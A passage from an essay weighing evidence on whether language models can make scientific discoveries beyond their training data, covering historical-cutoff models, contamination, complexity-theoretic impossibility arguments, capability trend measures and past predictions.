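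The Galileo example treats the number of texts on each side as the evidence. Galileo's telescope had shown that Venus goes through phases like the moon's, which ruled out Ptolemy's ancient system. But if the earth moved, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, and nobody detected that shift until the 1830s. Someone who weighed this evidence could reasonably have called the question open. A pretrained model would tend to repeat the majority view, but training on checkable answers can move it away from that view.

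### The Wright brothers

Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the geologist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying animal weighed much more than 50 pounds, although evolution had had plenty of time to produce one. Otto Lilienthal, the most successful glider pilot of the age, died after a crash in 1896. A model trained on this record might well have predicted that no flying machine would work. Wilbur Wright nevertheless wrote to the Smithsonian Institution in 1899 that he was convinced people could fly, and asked for its publications on the subject.

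He divided the task into three problems: wings, an engine, and a way to balance and steer. He and his brother Orville began with balance and steering, using kites and gliders. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from the standard formula,

$$L = k\,S\,V^2\,C$$

where L is the lift in pounds, S is the wing area in square feet, V is the speed of the air in miles an hour, and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. Engineers commonly set the constant k at 0.005. The brothers' own measurements gave about 0.0033, so the usual value overstated the lift by half. They built a small wind tunnel, tested well over a hundred model wings and made new tables for C. On 17 December 1903 their aeroplane stayed in the air for 59 seconds.

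This is a good example of people generating the data they needed. Reading alone would not have settled the value of k, because published measurements disagreed. It is a weaker example of a belief that defied the evidence, because birds and gliders flew and engines were getting lighter. Wilbur's confidence also fell when the data was bad. After the disappointment of 1901, he told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, though he kept experimenting.

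Other people with equally strong beliefs failed. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian, was just as sure about powered flight and had $50,000 from the US War Department, but his machine crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew. The same year, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and designed experiments that seemed to confirm it. A visitor, Robert Wood, secretly removed an essential part of the apparatus in the dark, and Blondlot went on seeing the rays. Blondlot also had a data-belief asymmetry, so the useful skill is choosing which unsupported ideas to pursue and testing them in a way that could prove them wrong.

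People can test an idea without believing it. The Wrights spent about $1,000 on their experiments. A sceptic who gave them a one in a hundred chance, but thought success would be worth a million dollars, should have valued the attempt at $10,000 and been willing to fund it. A model can do the same calculation. It can also reason from a premise to which it assigns a low probability, as GX-Chen's models did when they treated every explanation on their list as equally likely.

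Hunter (2024), in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, made a similar reply. He asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious, and it said no. When he told it to answer as a creative scientist who develops theories to justify unexpected phenomena, it speculated that consciousness might arise from the quantum states of the table's particles. Hunter concludes that a prompt can give a model beliefs that go beyond the data. He agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model which can't act on its surroundings can't discover anything new about them. But he describes an experiment as a sequence of actions, and says a model could learn to predict those actions as it predicts words.

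The table example shows that a model can easily produce an unsupported idea, but such an idea has little value on its own. Nobody knows how to test whether a table is conscious, and the model's output included no reason to pursue this idea over many others. So Hunter has answered the claim that models can't depart from the consensus, but he hasn't shown that doing so would lead them towards better theories.

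### Zahavy's missing jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes the supposed gap more precisely in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning, which Peirce explained with a bag of beans. In deduction, we know that all the beans in a bag are white and that these beans are from that bag, so we conclude that these beans are white. In induction, we draw many white beans from the bag and conclude that all the beans in it are white. In abduction, we find white beans on a table near a bag of white beans and guess that they came from the bag.

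Zahavy grants language models the first two. He thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, if given Einstein's assumptions. Recent results support him. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, each of which would take a leading expert nearly a day. The physicists marked several of its answers wrong before finding that the mistakes were in their own solutions. However, these problems required known methods and no new principles.

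The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy also concedes that models can do ordinary abduction, which means picking the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does. He denies that they can invent an explanation that nobody has yet put into words. He calls this step the jump, after a diagram in which Einstein drew a line leaping from experience to the axioms of a theory.

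His main reason is that a model learns by reducing the difference between its predictions and the data, and Newton's theory of gravity left almost no difference to reduce. Its one known error was in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the sun moves 43 seconds of arc per century further than the theory predicted. Mercury goes round the sun about 415 times in a century, so the error was less than a ten-millionth of its total motion. Astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Zahavy expects a machine would also have patched Newton's theory instead of replacing it.

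Einstein instead started from a thought experiment. A physicist stands in a closed box in empty space, and the box accelerates upwards. If she lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor meets both at the same moment, so they seem to fall together. Near the earth, Newton's theory gives the acceleration a of a falling object as

$$m_i\,a = m_g\,g$$

where g is the strength of gravity, mᵢ measures how hard the object is to accelerate and m₉ (the m with subscript g) measures how strongly gravity pulls it. Experiments had found the two masses equal to about one part in a billion, so everything falls with a = g. In Newton's theory this equality is a coincidence. Einstein proposed that the physicist cannot tell her box from a room on earth because, within a small region, acceleration and gravity have the same effects. This became the equivalence principle. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached it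 by imagining what the physicist would feel, which a system that only handles text can't do.

The argument works best against pretraining alone, since training barely changes a network that already predicts the data almost perfectly. But Zahavy's own history contains another kind of signal. Newton's gravity acts instantly at a distance, which conflicts with the field theory of electromagnetism, and he thinks an AI could find such a contradiction in the literature as it might find a bug in a program. A model rewarded for removing contradictions would still have a training signal even if every prediction were right. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was also in print. The remaining step was to treat this familiar coincidence as a principle, and Zahavy doesn't test whether a model can do that. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*,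 describe models' capacity for abduction as still poorly understood.

The patch that Zahavy expects from a machine, an unseen planet called Vulcan, was also the most sensible guess at the time. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had predicted. In 1859 he used the same reasoning to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but this time he was wrong.

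Zahavy calls today's language models "structurally incapable" of the jump, but he doesn't consider the limit permanent and proposes connecting them to world models. A video generator such as Google's Veo shows an apple falling because that is what usually happens next in videos. Google's Genie also lets a user act inside the scene, so a later version might let a model cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens. *Einstein World Models* (2026) makes a related proposal to add visual thought experiments to a model's written reasoning.

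A good simulation could help a model notice things, but I doubt that it would be enough to reach a new theory. It would show the hammer and feather landing together in both rooms. The model would still have to conclude that the two rooms are physically equivalent, and Zahavy himself identifies translating simulations into axioms as the bottleneck. Reaching that conclusion also may not require sensations, since people can understand Einstein's thought experiment from a few sentences without ever having floated in space.

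### A test with a cutoff date

In early 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested testing whether a model trained on what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, had proposed a related test in 2025, using a recent discovery that should not yet be in a model's training data.

Einstein described the equivalence principle in a review article he wrote in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. If a model were trained on everything written up to 1911, the jump to the equivalence principle would already be in its training data. The model would only need to do the rest of the work, which was long and difficult but which Zahavy already accepts that machines could do. To test the jump itself, the training texts should stop before the 1907 article.

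In a careful version of the test, a committee of experts chooses a breakthrough, assembles everything known just before it, and tells the system which problems scientists of the time were trying to solve. If the system requests an experiment, a team supplies the result if people could have obtained it in that period. Otherwise, the system may design another way to get the data. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The committee would still have to decide how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce, and how much time and computing power it may use.

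### The attempts so far

Several groups have trained language models only on old texts. The models most directly relevant to discovery are by Michael Hla and by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

| Model | Texts from before | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion |
| GPT-1905 (Hla) | 1905 | 3.29 billion | about 40 billion |
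| talkie (Levine and colleagues) | 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Hla's *GPT-1905* learned from books and newspapers that cover Max Planck's early work but not special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he trained GPT-1900 further, first on old physics texts and then with reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain. These included radioactive decay, the radiation from hot objects, and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The prompts presented the evidence, and the model had to reason about why the older physics failed. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and he calls it an earlier milestone on the way to a better version.

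That score doesn't amount to a rediscovery. Explaining why an old theory fails is easier than finding its replacement, and Hla knew which observations had turned out to matter. A physicist in 1899 had to pick them out from many other puzzles, most of which had ordinary solutions.

Levine and colleagues ask whether a model trained on old texts could come up with later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter or the computing machines in Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but they do not report trying this. The closest test they ran was on programming, which did not exist in the modern sense in 1930. They gave models trained on old texts some example programs in the language Python and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. The only correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter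 five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did slightly better, but all the models trained on old texts did far worse than models trained on the web.

### Later knowledge gets in

If a model did succeed, readers might suspect that it had seen the answer in its training data. Later text can slip in because old books often carry modern introductions and libraries record some dates wrongly. Levine and colleagues filtered their texts for anachronisms, yet an earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his laws. The final version still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. Hla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard version of his base model was trained on some text from after 1900, so he trained a cleaner one.

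Later training can bring in modern ideas too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers while talkie learned to follow instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 held practice conversations with it. After this process, a smaller version of talkie answered in the numbered lists typical of today's websites.

Leaks of later text into the training data are hard to detect. Levine and colleagues measured how well talkie predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events, and it did worse on events after 1930. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) shows that such a result doesn't rule out leaks. Descriptions of later years were harder to predict for a Chinese model whose texts end in 1840, but also for models whose texts did not stop there, including one trained on a collection that contained the test document. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) adds a test with direct questions about 2,344 events. Even that would miss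 a single paragraph about relativity in the training data, which might be enough for a model to reach the theory.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a current model to forget what came later doesn't reliably replace training a new one on old texts. Another option is to disguise the discovery, as Mishra, Sahu and colleagues do in *AInstein* by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms of their field.

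*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much disguising theories can change the result, and where the disguise fails. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter model five pairs of rival explanations and asked which explanation in each pair reinterpreted the evidence. One pair set Einstein's relativity against the theory of Hendrik Lorentz, who kept the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Two of the pairs were invented, and each pair came up twelve times. The researchers first used the real names, then replaced every name and symbol.

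| Pair | Real names | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented pairs | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model's apparent insight disappeared without the names. Relativity was the exception because the model recognised its formula, which contains the factor 1/√(1 − v²), even with different letters. The most famous discoveries are therefore the worst tests for a model that has read modern texts. This model was fairly small, and a larger one might judge the disguised pairs better, or might just recognise more of them.

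### Too little to read

Models trained only on old texts have the opposite problem. Felin and Holweg estimate that leading models in early 2024 trained on about 13 trillion tokens, fifty times as many as talkie. Software also made many mistakes when transcribing talkie's texts from scanned pages. In controlled experiments, models trained on such texts used computing power only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on texts transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

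*Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, found that talkie's conversational version appeared to struggle with the complexity of even fill-in-the-gap questions. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. That would be a great improvement, but such a model would still be very unlikely to discover a theory of gravity. Reinforcement learning might take it further, though the tasks and graders would have to contain no later physics.

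### Grading with hindsight

Examiners who know the right answer may read it into vague wording. If a model trained on old texts wrote that light consists of particles, the claim would sound like Einstein's 1905 explanation of the photoelectric effect. But Isaac Newton also thought that light consists of particles, and his books would be in the training data.

Relativity has the same difficulty. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains that Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether become shorter, which would hide the effect. In Einstein's theory moving objects also become shorter, but there is no ether and time has a different meaning. An examiner who looked only for shrinking objects would mistake Lorentz's theory for Einstein's.

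Examiners can use numerical predictions to separate some of these cases. In the early nineteenth century Johann von Soldner used Newton's physics to calculate that the sun should bend passing starlight by about 0.84 seconds of arc. Einstein got nearly the same figure in 1911. He doubled it to about 1.7 only in 1915, with the full theory of general relativity, and later observations supported the larger value. So the examiners should ask the model for the amount of bending and decide in advance what value it must reach. They should also count the failures, because a model that proposes a thousand theories may include a good one by chance. If a modern physicist has to pick it out, the physicist has done the part of the work that separated Wright from Blondlot.

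### What a pass or a failure would show

A clean pass would refute Zahavy's claim that language models can't make the jump, and it would be strong evidence against premise 3. It would show less about how often models could make such jumps. Some discoveries were within reach of several people at once. For example, the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the equations of general relativity at the same time as Einstein. A model that reproduced one of those discoveries might still miss an idea further from what people already thought.

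We would learn very little if today's historical models failed, because they fail at much easier tasks. Levine and colleagues have a useful control, talkie's "modern twin", which has the same design but was trained on the web. If the twin can't work through relativity when someone explains its principles, then talkie's failure to invent those principles is evidence about its size, not about the limits of learning from text. Almost every physicist alive in 1905 would have failed the test too, so even a much better model could fail and still have ordinary human ability.

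A series of increasingly large models with the same cutoff date would be more informative. If the larger ones became good at the physics of their own time but came no closer to the next theory, that would be the evidence Zahavy's argument now lacks.

Researchers can also give current models a problem that nobody has solved, so the answer can't have leaked into the training data. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published 83 pages on an approach to quantum gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems caused by the AI, and that the mathematician Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt". Chandrasekaran worked on it throughout, so it doesn't test what the model could do alone. There is also no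 accepted theory to compare it with, so physicists may need years to decide whether it is right.

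## Will more scale close the gaps?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims a mathematical proof that comes close to ruling out a machine that thinks as people do. In its thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia tries to build human-like AI by machine learning. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it, and none contains an error. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

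Her target is also very low. She needs a program of limited size that satisfies

$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

where A is the program, s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of those that would be human-like in that situation. If people might do any of 10 things out of a possible 1,000, a random choice is right 1 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that by a small margin, ε. The margin may shrink as n, the number of bits needed to describe a situation, grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time she tries.

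Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that it is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of n. For a situation of 100 bits, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must say which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, given a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

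Now suppose Ingenia had a fast method. She could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method on them, and test the resulting program on fresh strings. If the program predicted the labels better than chance, a good program would exist, so the first case would be true. If repeated attempts all failed, the second case would almost certainly be true. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so she can't have such a method.

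Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call today's systems "decoys" and expect them to go wrong in exponentially many situations, however much they improve. They add that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because an engineer who could quickly make and assemble the pieces would have solved the whole problem quickly.

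### Whose behaviour is in the data?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the argument describes the problem using examples of what people do, but its proof allows examples from any source whose samples a fast program could generate. A method that learns well from human behaviour might fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the proof would not rule it out. The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, but computer scientists have known that since the 1980s.

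He also shows that the proof would rule out too much. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so "human-like behaviour" could be replaced throughout by "the right labels for ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

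Van Rooij and her co-authors consider it important that the data is restricted to what a fast program can generate. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes very little. A fast program can produce gibberish that no person would write, or labels scrambled by a cryptographic function, which are infeasible to learn. Human behaviour has much more structure. For instance, a record of people's chess moves follows the rules of chess, and a learner can exploit that.

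People usually need pen and paper for long calculations. This is a problem for any attempt to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including a cryptographic one, so their behaviour is as hard to learn as anything else. If the data includes the written steps, learning becomes easier, and if it leaves them out, the task is no longer a natural one. Guerzhoy's objection, published in 2026 in the same journal as the proof, seems to me decisive against the proof as it stands, though not against every future proof. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is feasible.

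Results about the hardest cases are often a poor guide to practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network of just three artificial neurons. Deciding whether any setting of its parameters fits a given set of examples is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works. Engineers can still train networks with billions of parameters because the examples they use are not the worst possible ones. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) similarly argues that programs that prove theorems can improve greatly by looking up known results or splitting a proof into shorter ones, even though the hardest theorems stay as hard as before.

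An earlier proof of this sort dates from the 1980s, when David Chapman, then at MIT, showed that no feasible general method could let a robot plan for every contingency. Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can’t Dance* (2016) reports that he thought human-level AI might be possible in principle but saw little hope in the approaches then available. He was right about those approaches, but he couldn't infer from his theorem how well later ones would do on the plans that robots actually need.

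Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a second argument for impossibility in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They hold that people and their surroundings are complex systems that no mathematical model can capture well enough for general intelligence. Part of their case is that the world is "non-ergodic", which roughly means that even a very long record of the past doesn't settle how often things will happen in future. Share prices are a familiar example. This is a serious difficulty for a system that learns once and then stops. But people manage in the same unpredictable world without an exact model of it, by adjusting as they go.

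Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts such arguments by the kind of limit they involve. Many are about what a machine can learn from a feasible amount of data, even though they sound like claims about what it could ever compute. LeCun's argument about world models is one of these. A large enough network could represent a model of the world, so the dispute is over whether training on text would produce it. Guerzhoy adds that if no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language, evolution must have been exponentially lucky. This is an argument against claims about all physical processes, but not directly against van Rooij's theorem, since evolution didn't learn from recordings of human behaviour. Premise 3 is also mostly a claim about learning, so we have to look at what models have learned.

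### Excellent at one problem, poor at the next

The result of any such test depends on the choice of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a simple theorem to this effect. For example, a model that always succeeds at 99 kinds of task and always fails at the hundredth scores 99 per cent if all the tasks are equally common, but zero for someone who only needs the hundredth.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the abilities of today's models are especially confusing. In her June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, she says that when a person has one skill, we can often predict that they have similar ones, but that this doesn't work for AI. One of her examples is a problem from researchers at Apple, in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. He has 190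 kiwis, but a model that treats every number as relevant will subtract the five and answer 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this.

Those models are now several generations old, and Mitchell gives no results for their successors. The example shows how a model can get problems right without having learned to read them carefully, but it is poor evidence that a model released in late 2026 would make the same mistake.

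We know more about another of Mitchell's examples. In early 2024 she and Martha Lewis gave people and models puzzles about sequences of letters. If *abcd* becomes *abce*, what does *ijkl* become? People and models both answered *ijkm*. The researchers then changed the order of the alphabet, for example by swapping *b* and *u*, so that *rstb* should become *rstv*. People still did well, but the GPT models did much worse. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* reported this as evidence that models couldn't apply a familiar concept to a new alphabet.

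Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu suspected that the models had trouble with counting positions in an unfamiliar list, not with the analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code that could do the counting, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people. So a tool removed this failure within about a year, without a larger model.

Joshua Tenenbaum's more recent example contrasts models' perfect scores on a hard mathematics contest with their mistakes on one for young children. It too describes particular models at a particular time, but newer experiments confirm that performance is still uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mastered the ordinary blicket task but usually failed when the order of the objects mattered. The agents that Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues tested in 2026 could repair crashing machines for six days but couldn't tell a fatal objection from a minor one.

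Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, thinks the cause is fundamental. Mitchell quotes him saying in the autumn of 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In the same interview he compared two competitive programming students. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other does well after only 100 hours and will probably have the better career. Sutskever said today's models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then on variations of them.

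This is strong support for premise 3 in its narrow form, since Sutskever did as much as anyone to make scaling work. But he wasn't claiming that machines can't generalise. He now runs a company that aims to build superintelligence, and in that interview he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He expected it to need new research, not just more computing power.

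Unevenness alone doesn't rule out superintelligence. People are uneven too, since they can follow a joke but struggle to multiply two four-digit numbers, which a pocket calculator does easily. A machine could be just as uneven and still surpass people in every domain if its worst abilities were good enough. Premise 3 depends on whether those abilities improve, and whether they do so only when developers train on them directly.

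### Is there enough to learn from?

Scaling might also stop simply because people haven't written enough text. Van Rooij and colleagues say the shortage of good training data is one of the things we should expect given their theorem. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. Two years later they raised their estimate of the supply to about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, which they expected developers to use up between 2026 and 2032.

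With the corrected constants, the Chinchilla formula estimates that limited data adds 0.075 to the average loss at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and about 0.011 at 300 trillion, which is the most that further text could remove. The formula was fitted to far smaller training runs and may not hold at that size. But if it is roughly right, then for common subjects diminishing returns are a bigger problem than the shortage of text. The shortage matters most where people have written little, as with the new disease and its few dozen case reports.

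Developers can partly make up for a limited supply of text by reusing it. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on four times as much text. Further repetition helps less and less.

Developers can also have models write new text, called synthetic data. This risks what Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named model collapse. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain rare bird, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the bird (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A second model trained only on those documents could not learn about the bird, and neither could any later model trained the same way. Rare facts disappear first, and after several generations of models the text becomes repetitive. Matthias Gerstgrasser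 and colleagues later showed that the collapse doesn't happen if developers keep the original human text and add the synthetic text to it.

For a model to learn something new from synthetic examples, and not just avoid collapse, something other than the model has to decide which examples are right. One example is DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues described in 2024. A program drew random geometrical figures, used fixed rules to work out everything that followed from them, and traced back the steps to each conclusion to get a proof. This produced 100 million correct theorems with proofs, none written by a person. A language model trained on them, working with the rule-following program, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best earlier system had solved 10.

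Reinforcement learning on checkable answers relieves the shortage in the same way, because the model can learn from each attempt that passes the check. The supply of human text therefore limits narrow scaling much more than broad scaling. For broad scaling, the scarce resource is good problems with reliable checks, which are much easier to produce in geometry or programming than in history.

### What the trend lines measure

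Two measures show how fast models have improved under all these methods together. METR, a research organisation in California that tests AI systems, gives models tasks that it has also given to skilled people, and records how long the people took. It then fits a curve such as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. A horizon of one hour means that the model completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It says nothing about how long the model itself runs.

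METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. In March METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR gave only a lower limit, 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

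METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable, because its collection contains too few tasks that long. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the collection has ten tasks that take a person 20 hours, and b is 1. A model that completes five of them has a horizon of 20 hours, one that completes six has a horizon of 30 hours, and one that completes nine has a horizon of 180 hours. When a model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks, a few lucky runs or badly designed tasks can make the result several times higher or lower. So the measure can't show whether progress slowed down or sped up after the spring of 2026.

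The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' scores on many standard tests, called benchmarks. Epoch AI fits a curve in which a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, and account for old benchmarks having become too easy. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

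On this scale GPT-4 scored about 126, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the leading score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. Models that reason at length before answering appeared in the same year, so new training methods may have contributed to the acceleration. The timing doesn't prove this, because developers were also spending far more on computing power.

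Faults in benchmarks also affect any index made from them. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier ones. She also describes a network that learned to recognise cancerous skin lesions partly from the rulers doctors had placed beside them in the photographs. Landgrebe and Smith add that some tests are badly built and that developers optimise their systems for the tests. These faults can exaggerate progress, but they are less likely to explain all of it, since models have also improved on private and newly written tests, such as the games of ARC-AGI-3.

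Neither measure provides much evidence about the abilities in premise 2. METR's tasks come with instructions and a way of scoring the result, and a benchmark needs an answer key, so a model gets no credit for finding a question worth asking. Both also leave out physical skill, because they consist of work on a computer. These numbers therefore neither support nor refute the claim that models can't choose problems.

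### What became of earlier predictions?

Sceptics have often named particular things that language models would never do. In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. He said that no text explains this. GPT-4, which came out fourteen months later, correctly answered when asked what happens to the object.

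LeCun's reasoning was mistaken. People may seldom write that things on a table move with the table, but they do write about spilled coffee, trains and trays, and a network can draw on what these have in common. His remark was already on the internet by the time models answered his exact question correctly, so that answer proves little. But the models could also answer versions with different objects.

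Later that year, LeCun made a broader claim in an essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning, which The Yale Review quotes. They wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Nobody has refuted this, partly because developers stopped building such systems. The leading models now also train on images and on the results of their own actions, so even if one of them reached human-level intelligence, that would not show that language alone was enough.

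A list by the psychologist Gary Marcus is easier to check. In May 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk that AI would not be able to do certain things by 2029. These included translating any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer could verify, and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The prediction about proofs looks doubtful because many of the results in OpenAI's October release have proofs in Lean, though that still falls short of translating *any* proof. Marcus's prediction about the cook has held so far, with three years left. Robots have tidied kitchens they had never seen, but their error rates were too high for any restaurant to accept.

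Optimists also have a poor record. Mitchell recalls Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Hinton was thinking of reading scans, which is one of a radiologist's many tasks.

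These cases are too few, and too well known, to show how often either side is right. They do suggest that sceptics are more likely to be proved wrong when they describe a specific failure at a computer task, because developers can then test for it and train on it. Such failures have tended not to last. Sceptics' predictions about physical work and whole jobs have held up better.

### Which gaps have shrunk, and why

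Narrow scaling alone closed some gaps. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-3. In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight versions of different sizes on the same amount of text. The version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than one in ten three-digit additions right, while the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent right using the same method and no calculator. Earlier models had also approached the human standard in grammar as they grew, so neither weakness was a permanent limit of text prediction.

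Many of the failures that critics discussed have since shrunk for other reasons. Models coped with the altered alphabets once they had a tool, and extra training on better tests reduced their habit of seeking only confirming evidence. Performance in mathematics contests rose sharply once developers rewarded correct answers. The causes of the most recent advances are often impossible to identify. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply within six months, but developers don't publish how much of such a gain came from larger pretraining and how much from new kinds of practice. These improvements count against premise 3 in the broad sense. They are compatible with the narrow version and even support it somewhat, because developers would hardly have needed new methods if larger pretraining runs had been enough.

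There is no clear trend in either direction for a few abilities, including judging which questions matter, noticing that a framework has failed, and learning a new subject from a handful of cases. Most of the evidence comes from single studies of one or two models, and nobody has repeated the same measurement on each new generation, as METR has for software tasks. If repeated measurements showed no improvement, that would support the critics. Robots' physical skill does improve as their training data grows, though from a low level, so it doesn't belong in this group.

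### Learning after training

These last abilities may have a common cause. People acquire judgement over years of trying things and seeing how they turn out. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can use what happens during a task only while the record remains in its input. Researchers call the ability to keep learning after training "continual learning".

In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared teaching today's AI models to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. The first student plays badly and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody learns the instrument this way, however good the notes become. An agent that leaves notes for its next session is in much the same position, though notes work better for facts and procedures than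 for physical skills like playing an instrument.

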